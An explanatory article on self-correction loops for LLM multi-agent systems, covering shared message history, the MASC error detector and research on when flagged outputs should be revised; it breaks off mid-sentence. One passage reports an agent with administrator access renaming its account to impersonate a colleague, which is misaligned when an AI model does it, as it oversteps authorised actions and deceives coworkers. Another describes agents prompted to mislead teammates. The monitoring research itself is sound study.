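# Self-correction loops in LLM agent systems: when to revise a flagged output and how to write the result back to shared history

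## How agents share a history, and where a correction loop sits

A self-correction loop checks the outputs of a team of AI agents while they work on a task. When an output looks faulty, the loop has a model revise it and adds the result to the history that the agents read next. The agents run on large language models (LLMs) and carry almost nothing from one turn to the next except what that history contains, so a mistake or a bad correction in it can mislead every agent that reads it later.

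### Agents, steps and tool calls

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop." A tool is a program that the model can ask to use, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, known as a tool call. Ordinary code, not the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The code then sends the model the whole conversation again, with the request and its result at the end, and the model either asks for another tool or finishes.

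The harness is the code around the model. It builds the model's input, runs the tools and keeps track of the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. A correction loop belongs to the harness, so a developer can add one without changing the model.

A step is one turn by one agent: a message, a piece of reasoning or a tool call. In a team, the agents take turns. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction*, write the history available before step *t* as a list of pairs,

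H(t−1) = {(R₁, O₁), (R₂, O₂), …, (Rₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁)},

where R is the job of the agent that acted and O is what it produced. This is the shared history, and the tool results are part of it.

### Why the history matters so much

The model behind a chatbot does not remember the conversation from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the interface "stateless", meaning that the developer sends the full conversation with every request, and OpenAI describes its text generation requests in the same terms. Both companies now also offer to store the conversation on their servers, but this mostly changes who keeps the text. OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input to each new request.

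An agent that did a sum ten steps ago has no record of it except what is in the history. If somebody changes the number there, the agent has nothing to compare it with unless it can still read the invoice or the working.

Each message in the history has a role, a label for where the message came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, lists five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person making requests. Assistant messages hold the model's own output, and tool messages hold whatever a program returned. System instructions override developer instructions, which override user instructions. Text in assistant and tool messages has no authority to instruct the model unless a higher-ranking message grants it some. Other providers assign roles differently.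 In Anthropic's loop, for example, the tool result goes inside a user message.

The application sets each message's role, regardless of who wrote the message. Anthropic tells developers that they may insert "synthetic" assistant messages that Claude never wrote. In its developer reference, OpenAI presumes that assistant messages came from the model. A correction loop can therefore record the same sentence as the agent's own earlier work or as a user's remark, and the next agent has little besides the role label to tell the two apart.

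How much of this a second agent reads depends on how the developer connected the two. UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute to its software for testing models, describes two common arrangements. In a handoff, the receiving agent sees the whole message history except system messages, and adds its own messages to that history when it is done. When one agent calls another as a tool, the called agent sees a single piece of text and returns only its last message. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents also passes on the entire conversation at a handoff, unless the developer installs a filter. Long tasks can also involve compaction, in which a model summarises a history that has grown too long and the agent continues from the summary, so an error that gets into the summary remains after the original message is gone.

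### An invoice for $1,000

Suppose a company pays its bills with three agents that share one full history. An invoice arrives for 40 units at $25 each. The invoice reader records the total as $10,000 instead of $1,000. The approver reads that figure, checks it against the budget and approves it. The payer reads the approval and sends the money.

| Step | Agent | What goes into the history | What changes outside it |
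|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice reader | 40 units at $25, total $10,000 | Nothing |
| 2 | Approver | Approval to pay $10,000 | Nothing |
| 3 | Payer | A call to the payment tool for $10,000, and the tool's confirmation | $10,000 leaves the account |

The approver and the payer did their jobs correctly on the figure they had. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) describe the general pattern, in which an unsupported statement enters the shared context and later agents treat it as a valid premise. In their example, one agent gives a confident answer about taking aspirin daily based on incomplete evidence, and a second agent accepts it after a superficial check.

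The approver could have caught the mistake, because the history contains both the quantity and the price, and 40 times 25 is 1,000, not 10,000. Failed runs typically contain unused evidence like this. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using an LLM to read and annotate each run in full. In 72% of the runs, a message or tool result that contradicted the mistake was already in the history by the time the run failed, and in 88% of those cases the agents did nothing with it. These figures depend on the judgment of the annotating model, which rated its own confidence as high for fewer than half of the runs, but even with a sizeable error rate, the agents would have left a lot of evidence unused.

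### The five decisions

A correction loop adds a reviewer that checks the agents' outputs. The loop requires five decisions, and designers often combine several of them without saying so.

1. Flag. A detector examines the step and signals that it may be faulty. Many detectors produce a score and flag anything above a chosen threshold. A flag can be wrong.
2. Decide whether to act. The loop can intervene now, or let the agents carry on and look again later.
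3. Revise. A correction agent, meaning a model called to revise the flagged output, produces a new version. For the invoice, this should be a total of $1,000, though nothing guarantees it.
4. Write back. The loop puts the result into the shared history. It might swap the new total for the old one, or leave the old one visible and add a message correcting it.
5. Continue. The agents resume from the next step, or go back and redo work that used the faulty output, or stop and ask a person.

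MASC, the system that Shen and colleagues built, settles the second decision with the threshold alone and the fourth by always replacing the original.

The second decision, whether to intervene or wait, is easy to overlook. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate choice because agents often recover without help. In its set of 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop software, the agents recovered from 725 on their own. In one case, an agent looking up a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" into it. It noticed one step later, and three steps after that it had reopened the airline's site to resume the search. Recovery here means that the agent got past that particular error, whether or not it finished the task. If agents recover from about half of all errors on their own, a loop that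 revises every flagged step will do a lot of unnecessary work, and each unnecessary revision could introduce a new error.

Flagging also accomplishes little unless the later decisions go well. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, and in none of them did the response remove the faulty state. (They looked only at failures, so any run that a good correction rescued is missing from the sample. The result can't be read as a success rate for correction in general.)

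### What a loop does that a final check or retraining does not

An alternative is to check the finished answer, which is simpler and may be enough when the only product is text. But Sakib and Das point out that such a check may show that an answer lacks support without showing when the failure began or which agent contributed to it. In the invoice case, the final output is a report that the company has paid its supplier, so a careful checker would find the $9,000 overpayment only after the money had been sent.

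An error can occur long before its symptom becomes visible. In the runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median length of this gap was 67% of the run. Anything the agents did in between may have built on the mistake.

Retraining works on a different object. Duan and colleagues write an agent's choice of its next action as

aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | g, τ≤ₜ),

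which means that the agent draws the action from a policy π, given the goal g and the history so far, τ≤ₜ. The policy is, roughly, the model's learned behaviour. Retraining changes π, at considerable expense, and the change carries over to every later task. A correction loop leaves π alone and changes τ. This is cheap enough to do in the middle of a job, but the benefit is local: the next invoice starts with a fresh history, and the reader is exactly as likely to misplace a zero as it was before.

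### Wrong, forbidden or unusual

A detector can flag a step because the output is wrong, because it breaks a rule, or because it is merely unusual. These reasons often coincide, but they call for different responses, so not every flag should be treated as an error.

The $10,000 total is wrong. There is a right answer, and a correction agent that can multiply will find it.

Suppose the total really is $10,000, and the company requires a second approval for anything above $5,000. If the payer sends the money after one approval, the amount is right but the payment is still improper. Recalculating won't help, because the payer needed to stop and get permission. Wang and colleagues define a task by listing the authorised actions and the conditions that must keep holding, separately from the goal, so an agent can reach the goal and still violate the rest. They describe one agent in a simulated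 workplace that neither reached its goal nor kept to the authorised actions. It had to get some information from a colleague named Alex Turner over the company chat. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Renaming the account would have been unauthorised even if the agent had got the information.

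An unusual output may be correct. If a supplier who normally bills a few hundred dollars sends a genuine invoice for $10,000, a detector that has learned what normal invoices look like will probably flag it. MASC's detector works this way. It learns only from normal runs, so nobody has to collect and label examples of errors in advance. But its flag is only evidence of an error, and an instruction to "fix" the output may lead a correction agent to change a correct figure. The detector can also miss an error that looks normal. If the reader had recorded $1,100 instead of $1,000, the total would have been wrong but not unusual.

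### Before, between and after

The same misplaced zero can come to light at different points, and the repair gets harder each time.

If the loop catches the error before anyone reads the reader's output, fixing it takes a one-line change, because nobody has relied on the figure yet. Correction loops handle this case best, at least when the flag and the revision are both right.

If the approver has already used the reader's $10,000 figure, changing the reader's line to $1,000 leaves the history with a $1,000 invoice followed by a $10,000 approval. The payer now has two figures, and the $10,000 one is in the message addressed to it. The loop has to deal with the approval too, perhaps by rerunning the approver's step.

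Once an agent has made a payment, editing the history does not return the money. OpenAI warns in the *Model Spec* that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) calls the history the "record" and the actual state of databases and files the "world". A correction that changes only the record can leave the two in disagreement.

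Whether an error is caught before an action runs depends partly on the system's design. The model only requests a tool call and the harness runs it, so the harness can hold the request while a detector checks it. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a detector that works at this point, warning the agent of a possible error and leaving the agent to work out what to do about it. *ProMAS* (2026) criticizes MASC for diagnosing errors only after the action has run. This delay hardly matters for the invoice reader, since its output is only text and the loop can still revise it before the approver sees it. It matters for the payer, because an error found after a transfer means asking for a refund instead of stopping the payment.

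The designer of a correction loop must decide two things. The first is when to revise a flagged output, given that the flag may be false, the agent may recover without help, and the correction agent may make things worse. The second is whether the history should then contain only the corrected figure or both the mistake and its correction.

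## How a faulty step is flagged and replaced: the MASC system

MASC (Metacognitive Self-Correction) is a complete correction loop, from the score that raises a flag to the replacement of the original output. Shen and colleagues released it in October 2025 with the scoring formula and the correction agent's prompt, so readers can trace how a flag is raised and what happens when a sound output is flagged. A revised version appeared in the Findings of ACL in July 2026, with somewhat different detection results.

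### Why a faulty step looks normal on its own

Shen and colleagues first measured how much one faulty agent can harm a team's accuracy. They arranged agents in a chain (each passes its work to the next), a complete graph (every agent reads every other) and a random graph. They then used a prompt to force one randomly chosen agent to produce misleading output. The teams worked on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school maths word problems) and AQuA (algebra questions). Accuracy dropped on all three in every arrangement, including by 51.9 percentage points on AQuA with the random graph.

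This test is harsh because it uses an agent instructed to mislead, which is quite different from an agent that makes one mistake while trying to answer correctly. The figure is therefore better evidence of how badly a team can fail than of how much harm a mistake usually does. It still shows that the other agents do not reliably catch a bad message on their own.

Shen and colleagues found that faulty steps are hard to tell from normal ones by comparing embeddings of their messages. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so one can treat each text as a point in space and measure distances. They used BERT, an older language model, to embed the normal and faulty steps in a collection of failed runs. In the automatically generated half of the collection, the average faulty step was only 0.25 away from the average normal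 step, while the typical spread among normal steps was 1.45.

In the invoice example from the previous section, "Approved: $10,000" reads like any other approval. It is wrong because an earlier line lists 40 units at $25 each, which total $1,000. A detector given only the approval can't catch the error. Adding some history isn't enough to solve the problem. When Shen and colleagues combined each step with its nearest neighbour from the history, the spread among normal steps shrank from 1.45 to 1.10, but the gap between normal and faulty steps grew only modestly, so the detector has to learn which parts of the history matter.

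Early errors are even harder to detect because there is hardly any history to compare them with. In the automatically generated runs, a considerable portion of the errors occurred in the first 20% of the steps. The invoice reader's misplaced zero, for example, occurs at step 1, when the detector has only the task description.

### How the detector scores a step

MASC's detector predicts what the embedding of the next step should be, then measures how far the actual step's embedding is from that prediction.

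A small embedding model turns the task, each agent's role description and each earlier output into vectors (lists of numbers). For every earlier step, the system joins the role vector to the output vector, so the same sentence has a different combined vector when it comes from the approver than when it comes from the payer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, then processes the task and the earlier steps in order, with one vector per step instead of the full text to keep the input short. Only the small layers around Llama are trained, and the last of these produces x̂ₜ, a prediction of the embedding of step *t*.

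After the agent acts, MASC embeds the actual step as xₜ. Its prediction, x̂ₜ, is also an embedding, so when the two differ, the system has no text showing what the agent should have written.

The detector also learns a prototype, p, a single vector that represents the centre of normal steps. Training uses only normal runs. It pushes the predictions closer to the real steps and, with a smaller weight, towards the same direction as the prototype. The prototype gives the detector a reference for normal steps when the history is short.

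At run time, the score for step *t* is

s(t) = α‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖² + β(1 − cos(x̂ₜ, p)).

The part with α is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the predicted and the real embedding. It is zero if the agent's step matches the prediction exactly. The part with β is the prototype term. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so this term runs from 0 to 2. The constants α and β set how much each part counts.

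In a toy case with two-dimensional vectors and α = β = 1, let the prediction be x̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the prototype be p = (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so the prototype term is 0.4.

- If the real step is x = (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and the score is 0.48.
- If the real step is x = (0, 1), the squared distance is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, and the score is 0.80.

With a threshold of 0.6, the loop would let the first output through and flag the second.

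The prototype term is 0.4 in both cases because it does not include xₜ. It compares the prediction with the prototype, and the prediction depends only on what happened before step *t*. The term therefore measures how unusual the situation is, whatever the agent then does. In an unusual situation, such as dealing with a new supplier, every possible output starts with a higher score, so a smaller surprise is enough to trigger a flag.

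So the prototype term can't separate a good first step from a bad one on the same task. It may still improve detection through training, where it stabilizes the predictions. When Shen and colleagues removed the prototype, detection got worse, especially at early steps.

Because reconstruction error measures the distance between embeddings, it could also easily miss a wrong number. An extra zero barely changes what a sentence is about, so "total $10,000" and "total $1,000" probably get similar embeddings. An agent that wanders off its task should be much easier to detect.

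### What happens above the threshold

The rule for acting on the score is simple. If O is the agent's output, H the history before it, P the correction instruction and δ the threshold, then the output that goes into the history is

Õₜ = Oₜ, if s(t) ≤ δ
Õₜ = π_corr(Hₜ₋₁, Oₜ, P), if s(t) > δ,

where π_corr is the correction agent. (The 2025 paper has a slip here. Its first line prints Õₜ on both sides, which defines the output as itself. The surrounding description makes clear that an unflagged output passes through unchanged.)

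The correction agent's answer then replaces the original in the history, so later agents never see the earlier version. If the revision is right, the approver reads "total $1,000" and is unaffected by the mistake. But if the detector flags a correct $1,000 and the correction agent changes it to $10,000, the approver can't tell that the figure was changed.

Shen and colleagues describe using a dedicated correction agent instead of calling the original agent again. But their prompt assigns the model the role of the flagged agent, and tells it that it produced the response earlier and that an anomaly detector has flagged that response as "potentially incorrect". The distinction may not matter much in practice. All the agents in the main experiments ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so a second copy given the invoice reader's role is more or less the same agent with a new instruction.

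The correction agent's prompt includes the task, the original response and, where available, the previous steps. The agent must first state whether a correction is needed. If it isn't, the agent repeats the original response. If the agent finds an error "or find[s] a better answer", it supplies a new response. A false flag therefore does no harm as long as the agent repeats the original response, and the loop depends on it doing so even after being told that something may be wrong.

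The detector produces only a distance score, so the correction agent gets no reason for the flag. A score of 0.80, for example, doesn't show whether the error is in the total, the quantity or the supplier's name. *AgentDropoutV2* (2026) describes a loop that intervenes at the same point but gives its correction model retrieved indicators of error to check the output against. That loop can also reject an output so that it never reaches the other agents, whereas MASC always passes something on.

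### How well the detector finds errors

Shen and colleagues tested the detector on Who&When, a dataset of failed runs from Zhang, Yin and colleagues' *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The runs come from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems, some hand-crafted and others generated by an algorithm, and each run is labeled with the agent and step responsible for the failure. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried identified the right agent in 53.5% of the runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

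The MASC experiments use two measures. Exact-step accuracy is the share of runs in which the detector picks the labelled step. AUC-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. These are the results when the detector does not have access to the correct final answer, which is the situation of any live loop:

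| Detector | Hand-crafted: AUC-ROC | Hand-crafted: exact step | Automated: AUC-ROC | Automated: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini judging step by step | 50.7% | 14.3% | 30.4% | 8.6% |
| BERT classifier | 72.9% | 13.8% | 67.2% | 13.7% |
| LLM classifier | 65.8% | 19.0% | 65.4% | 17.0% |
| MASC | 77.8% | 20.8% | 75.6% | 21.7% |

MASC beat the two classifiers without the labelled examples of errors they were trained on. GPT-4o-mini did worse than chance on the automated runs, tending to rate sound steps as more suspicious than faulty ones. Oddly, MASC did worse when it was given the right answer, with an AUC-ROC of about 69% on hand-crafted runs and 70% on automated runs.

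MASC needs normal runs to learn from, and Shen and colleagues trained it on 20% of the Who&When runs. But every run in Who&When failed, and they don't explain how they got normal examples from failed runs.

The largest margin in the 2025 version is 8.47 points, over the BERT classifier on the automated runs. In the version Shen and colleagues published in 2026, the largest improvement when the correct answer is not provided is 7.8%. They also added a test on AgentErrorBench, where they report consistent gains. This benchmark, from *AgentDebug*, extends the detection results beyond Who&When to household tasks in a text simulation, research questions and shopping on a simulated website.

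A detector can rank steps well and still fail to pick out the faulty one. *ProMAS* uses MASC as a baseline and also reports scores for random guessing. In the hand-crafted runs, MASC finds the labelled step 20.8% of the time, a real improvement on the 4.2% for random guessing. In the automated runs, MASC's 21.7% is barely better than the 19.1% for guessing, which is presumably so high because the runs are short. Over the whole dataset, MASC scores 21.6% and random guessing 14.4%.

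*ProMAS* also criticizes fixed thresholds like MASC's, arguing that risk scores drift upwards as a conversation grows longer and more complex, even when nothing is wrong, so a threshold low enough to catch early errors will produce false alarms later. Its own detector mainly looks for sudden jumps in the score. This sounds sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. *ProMAS* finds the exact step in 23.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for MASC. Its percentages fit a test set of 148 runs, which would make the difference two runs. It does raise flags earlier, after 27% of the log on average, compared with 42% for MASC.

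Exact-step accuracy may somewhat understate how well all of these detectors perform. Wang and colleagues found that faults often enter a run before the step that human annotators call decisive, so a detector that flags the true origin can be marked wrong. Other steps contain errors that never matter. Of the step-level errors collected in *MASIF* (2026), 20.3% were recognised and repaired by the same agent in the same turn or the next. Flagging such an error is correct in one sense, but it would count as a false alarm if the label marks the cause of failure.

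A more serious limitation is that Who&When contains no successful runs. *MAS-Gate* (2026) describes it as a benchmark for working out who was responsible after a failure. A live loop operates before the outcome is known, so it also has to monitor healthy runs and mostly leave them alone. A dataset of failures can't measure how often it would do that.

*AgentForesight* (2026) comes closer to the live problem because its dataset includes safe runs and its detector must choose between "continue" and "alarm" after each step. Even models much newer than GPT-4o-mini still have trouble with this. In one case, a search agent returned the town of Horwich at step 3 when the right answer was Bolton. Gemini-3-Flash raised the alarm at step 2, over the manager's plan, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified the whole run as safe. The detector trained for the task attributed the error to the right agent, but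 at step 5 instead of step 3.

### Most flags can be wrong even if the detector is good

Because sound steps usually far outnumber faulty ones, an AUC-ROC of 78% does not mean the detector is right about four times out of five.

Suppose that 10% of steps are faulty, and that a detector flags 60% of the faulty steps and 20% of the sound ones. (These rates are illustrative. Shen and colleagues give neither the threshold they used nor the share of sound steps it flagged.) In 1,000 steps, the detector flags 60 of the 100 faulty ones and 180 of the 900 sound ones. In three quarters of those 240 cases, the correction agent receives a sound output.

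In general, if a share q of steps is faulty, and the detector flags a share a of the faulty steps and a share b of the sound ones, then

share of flags that are right = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

The rates in the example are about what one should expect from a detector as good as MASC's. If the scores of sound and faulty steps follow two bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC-ROC of 78%, catching 60% of the faulty steps means flagging about 20% of the sound ones. Raising the threshold improves the flags, but fewer errors get caught. Under the same assumptions:

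| Sound steps flagged | Faulty steps flagged | Flags per 1,000 steps | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 240 | 25% |
| 5% | 29% | 74 | 39% |
| 1% | 11% | 20 | 55% |

Even in the last row, nearly half the flags are wrong, and the detector misses 89 of the 100 faulty steps. The share of wrong flags rises as agents make fewer errors. If only 2% of steps are faulty, only about 6% of flags are correct for the detector that flags 60% of faulty steps and 20% of correct ones, and in a run without errors every flag is false.

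Such a loop need not do harm. The correction agent might leave nearly all the sound outputs alone and repair most of the faulty ones, but detection scores can't show whether it does.

### Whether the teams got more answers right

Shen and colleagues added MASC to four kinds of team: the chain, the complete graph, the random graph, and a debate in which agents argue over the answer. They tested each on MMLU, GSM8K, AQuA, MultiArith and SVAMP (two more sets of maths word problems), and HumanEval (a set of programming tasks). Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of team and benchmark.

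Adding MASC raised the average score across the six benchmarks slightly, from 84.5% to 86.0% for the chain, from 85.3% to 86.4% for the random graph, and from 87.5% to 88.9% for the debate. For the complete graph, the 2025 paper reports a starting average of 82.16%, but the six scores in that row average 83.16%, so the gain is 1.7 points, not 2.7. With that correction, the mean gain across the four teams is about 1.4 points (the paper reports 1.29). The debate team without MASC beat each of the other three teams with it, so for this model the choice of team mattered at least as much as adding a correction loop.

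Some of the individual gains are too small to mean much. On MMLU, the chain gained 0.56 points, which is less than one of the test's 153 questions. The GSM8K results are more solid, since MASC added between 26 and 42 correct answers on 1,319 questions, depending on the team. All 24 comparisons came out positive, which would be surprising if the loop did nothing, though they share the same questions and so are not independent.

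The most informative experiment keeps the correction step and swaps the detector. These are the GSM8K results:

| Detector | Chain | Complete graph | Random graph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.30% | 86.10% | 86.90% | 87.10% |
| MASC | 90.51% | 89.25% | 88.91% | 89.56% |
| BERT classifier | 89.12% | 85.12% | 88.53% | 87.59% |
| LLM classifier | 87.65% | 83.27% | 87.82% | 86.25% |
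| GPT-4o-mini judging step by step | 87.23% | 84.29% | 87.21% | 86.24% |

With two of the three weaker detectors, the team did worse on average than with no correction at all, probably because false flags sent sound outputs to the correction agent, which made some of them worse. All three weaker detectors lowered the team's score in the complete graph, where every agent reads every other agent's output, so a bad revision reaches the most agents. The LLM classifier lowered the score there by 2.83 points, or about 37 questions.

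AUC-ROC doesn't fully predict these outcomes. On the automated half of Who&When, the BERT classifier scored 67.2% and the LLM classifier 65.4%, yet on GSM8K one helped slightly and the other did harm. A benchmark score alone therefore can't tell a developer whether a detector is good enough to act on. That also depends on how many false flags it raises at the chosen threshold and how often the particular team of agents makes errors.

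*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* provides separate evidence that GPT-4o-mini spoils correct answers. When the model corrected its own work, it introduced errors at a rate of 2%, and its accuracy fell by 6.2 points. A prompt that made it verify the answer first reduced the rate to zero and turned the loss into a gain of 0.2 points. MASC's prompt also requires the correction agent to decide whether a correction is needed, which may have limited such errors.

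The main results and appendices report only MASC's net effect. They do not include counts of how many sound outputs the detector flagged, how often the correction agent decided to make a change, or how many right answers became wrong. On the chain, MASC gained 29 questions on GSM8K, which could mean 29 answers repaired and none spoiled, or 100 repaired and 71 spoiled. Improving the loop would mean catching more errors in the first case and leaving more outputs alone in the second.

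### What Shen and colleagues did not test

Every MASC experiment replaced the flagged step with its correction, so the results can't show whether replacement is better than, for example, leaving the original visible and adding a correction after it. The experiments also didn't include a loop that flags steps at random, which would have helped to separate the benefit of the detector from the benefit of a second pass by GPT-4o-mini.

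The six benchmarks for the full loop all end in an answer or a piece of code. No agent sends an email or moves money, so replacing a message always removes the whole error. AgentErrorBench includes tasks in which agents act on a simulated environment, but it tests detection rather than the full loop. In the invoice case, MASC's results are relevant to the reader's total and perhaps to the approval, but they provide no evidence about the payment.

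*Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) tests CAVERT, a system that checks an action before it takes effect and describes what is wrong with it. If an agent is about to place an order based on an out-of-date approval, CAVERT directs it to refresh the approval before revising the order. The paper compares CAVERT with a set of rules that had the same power to hold an action back. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, agents succeeded in 122 of 180 cases with CAVERT's findings, compared with 89 under the rules. On command-line tasks, the number of repairs that broke nothing else rose from 51 to 75 out of 180. MASC's correction agent gets no such guidance and might do better with it.

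MASC's performance with current models is also hard to predict. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and stronger agents make fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the flags would be false. A stronger correction agent might be better at recognising false flags, but newer models are not reliably better at avoiding harmful revisions. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points from correcting itself, while GPT-5 lost accuracy.

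## When a flagged output should be revised

Acting on a flag can rescue a run that was about to fail or spoil one that was going well. The published results for MASC combine these effects into a single net gain. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) counted rescued and spoiled runs separately by running agents on the same tasks with and without a loop that could intervene. Their detector predicted failure very accurately, but in most of their tests the agents did better without the loop.

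### The break-even failure rate

Whether a loop helps depends on three rates:

- p, the failure rate, is the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own.
- r, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that become successes when the loop intervenes.
- d, the disruption rate, is the share of the agent's successes that become failures when the loop intervenes.

The loop turns p·r of all tasks from failures into successes and (1 − p)·d from successes into failures, so

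change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r + p·d > d, which means

p > d / (r + d).

This condition is harder to meet for better agents. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks has nine successes that revision could spoil for every failure it could repair, so the loop helps only if d is less than a ninth of r.

Vasudev and colleagues tried the condition in a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed 89.3% of the time on its own. With the loop, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%, and the agent was above it. The expected gain was

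0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.060 = 0.047,

or 4.7 percentage points. If the same loop had worked on tasks that the agent failed only half the time, the result would have been 0.06 − 0.28, a loss of 22 points.

The pilot's d is a rough estimate because an agent that fails 89% of the time has few successes to disrupt. The percentages are consistent with 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each) in which the agent succeeded 16 times on its own and the loop lost nine of those successes. Nine out of 16 is compatible with a true rate from about 33% to 77%, which would put the break-even point between 73% and 87%. Chance also contributes to d, since an agent that usually fails a task may succeed once and then fail the next attempt without any intervention. These reversals happen in both directions and roughly cancel in the net change, but they make d an unreliable measure of the damage the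 loop itself does.

When all three rates come from the same runs, the condition is true by definition. It is a prediction only when a developer measures r and d in a pilot and applies them to new tasks. In the full ALFWorld test of 202 tasks, the pilot's rates correctly predicted a gain but overestimated its size. The agent failed 94.2% of those tasks on its own, so the rates implied a gain of about 8 points, but rollback, the response that had done best in the pilot, gained 2.1 points.

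### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The detector in these experiments, which Vasudev and colleagues call a critic, is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on 7,636 steps, each labelled by whether the run ended in success. On tasks it had not seen, its AUC-ROC was 94%. (MASC's 78% is for a different job, picking out the faulty step instead of predicting whether the run will fail.)

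The critic raised a flag when it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, up to three times per run. The loop then responded with either a rollback or an appended warning. A rollback undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. An appended warning left the action in place and added a message that the critic predicted failure and that the agent should reconsider. The critic did not identify what was wrong in either case.

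Vasudev and colleagues tested both responses with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, which they rescaled to make the critic less overconfident. This gave four variants for each of three agents. Besides ALFWorld, they used HotPotQA (questions that require facts from several documents) and GAIA (general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and other tools).

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Best of four variants | Worst of four variants |
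|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

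On HotPotQA, even the best variant for MiniMax-M2.1 lowered its score by 26 points, while the best variant for GLM-4.7 caused no loss. One reason is that calibration cut the number of interventions by 71% for GLM but only 3% for MiniMax. MiniMax also often ran out of steps after being interrupted, and the share of its HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

The only clear gain is the 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, which came from the appended warning. Vasudev and colleagues report p = 0.014 for this gain, but they calculate that the test could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more. They treat the result as evidence of the direction of the effect, not its size. The losses on HotPotQA and GAIA are much larger, although GAIA has only 30 tasks.

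Pooling HotPotQA and GAIA, the paper gives these rates for each agent:

| Agent | r | d | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 25% | 15% | 38% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17% | 22% | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12% | 35% | 74% |

On HotPotQA, all three agents failed less often than their break-even rates and, as expected, none of them gained. On GAIA, GLM failed 66% of the tasks and Qwen 81%. The pooled rates imply gains of around 10 points for both, but both got worse. The counts behind the pooled rates also imply far more failures than the main results do, so the table is safer to use for ranking the agents than for calculations. A developer therefore needs to run the pilot with the same agent on the same kind of task. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks and a safety margin above the break-even rate.

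### Moving the threshold did not fix it

Changing the 60% threshold did not eliminate the losses when Vasudev and colleagues tried six values from 40% to 90%, using Qwen on HotPotQA with calibrated rollback. Success ranged from 43% to 54% with no clear pattern, always below the 57% that the agent managed alone.

They also tested random flags in place of the critic's, which the MASC experiments did not do. Intervening at random, at the critic's usual rate, gave 49% success, compared with 51% for the critic at its standard threshold and 54% at its best threshold. Intervening at a random half of all steps gave 41.7%. The critic may have been slightly better than chance at choosing when to intervene, but most of the loss came from intervening at all.

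The timing of the interventions explains much of the damage. In every disrupted run, the agent working alone had reached the right answer within its first two steps. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. Alone, Qwen immediately and correctly answered "gweilo". With the loop, the critic intervened three times, and the agent finally gave the answer in Chinese characters instead of the English form the question required.

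Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening in the first two steps. This makes sense for questions that an agent can often answer at once, but it may not suit longer tasks. When they allowed interventions only after step 5, Qwen scored 53% on HotPotQA, about the same as with the critic. On ALFWorld, the same rule eliminated the gain. Success was 5.8% with the warning, the same as without any intervention, and 4.3% with rollback.

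Even a perfect critic would have helped only modestly. Vasudev and colleagues estimated what would happen on HotPotQA if the loop used calibrated rollback only in runs that were going to fail. They compared this with running the agent twice and always picking the better result:

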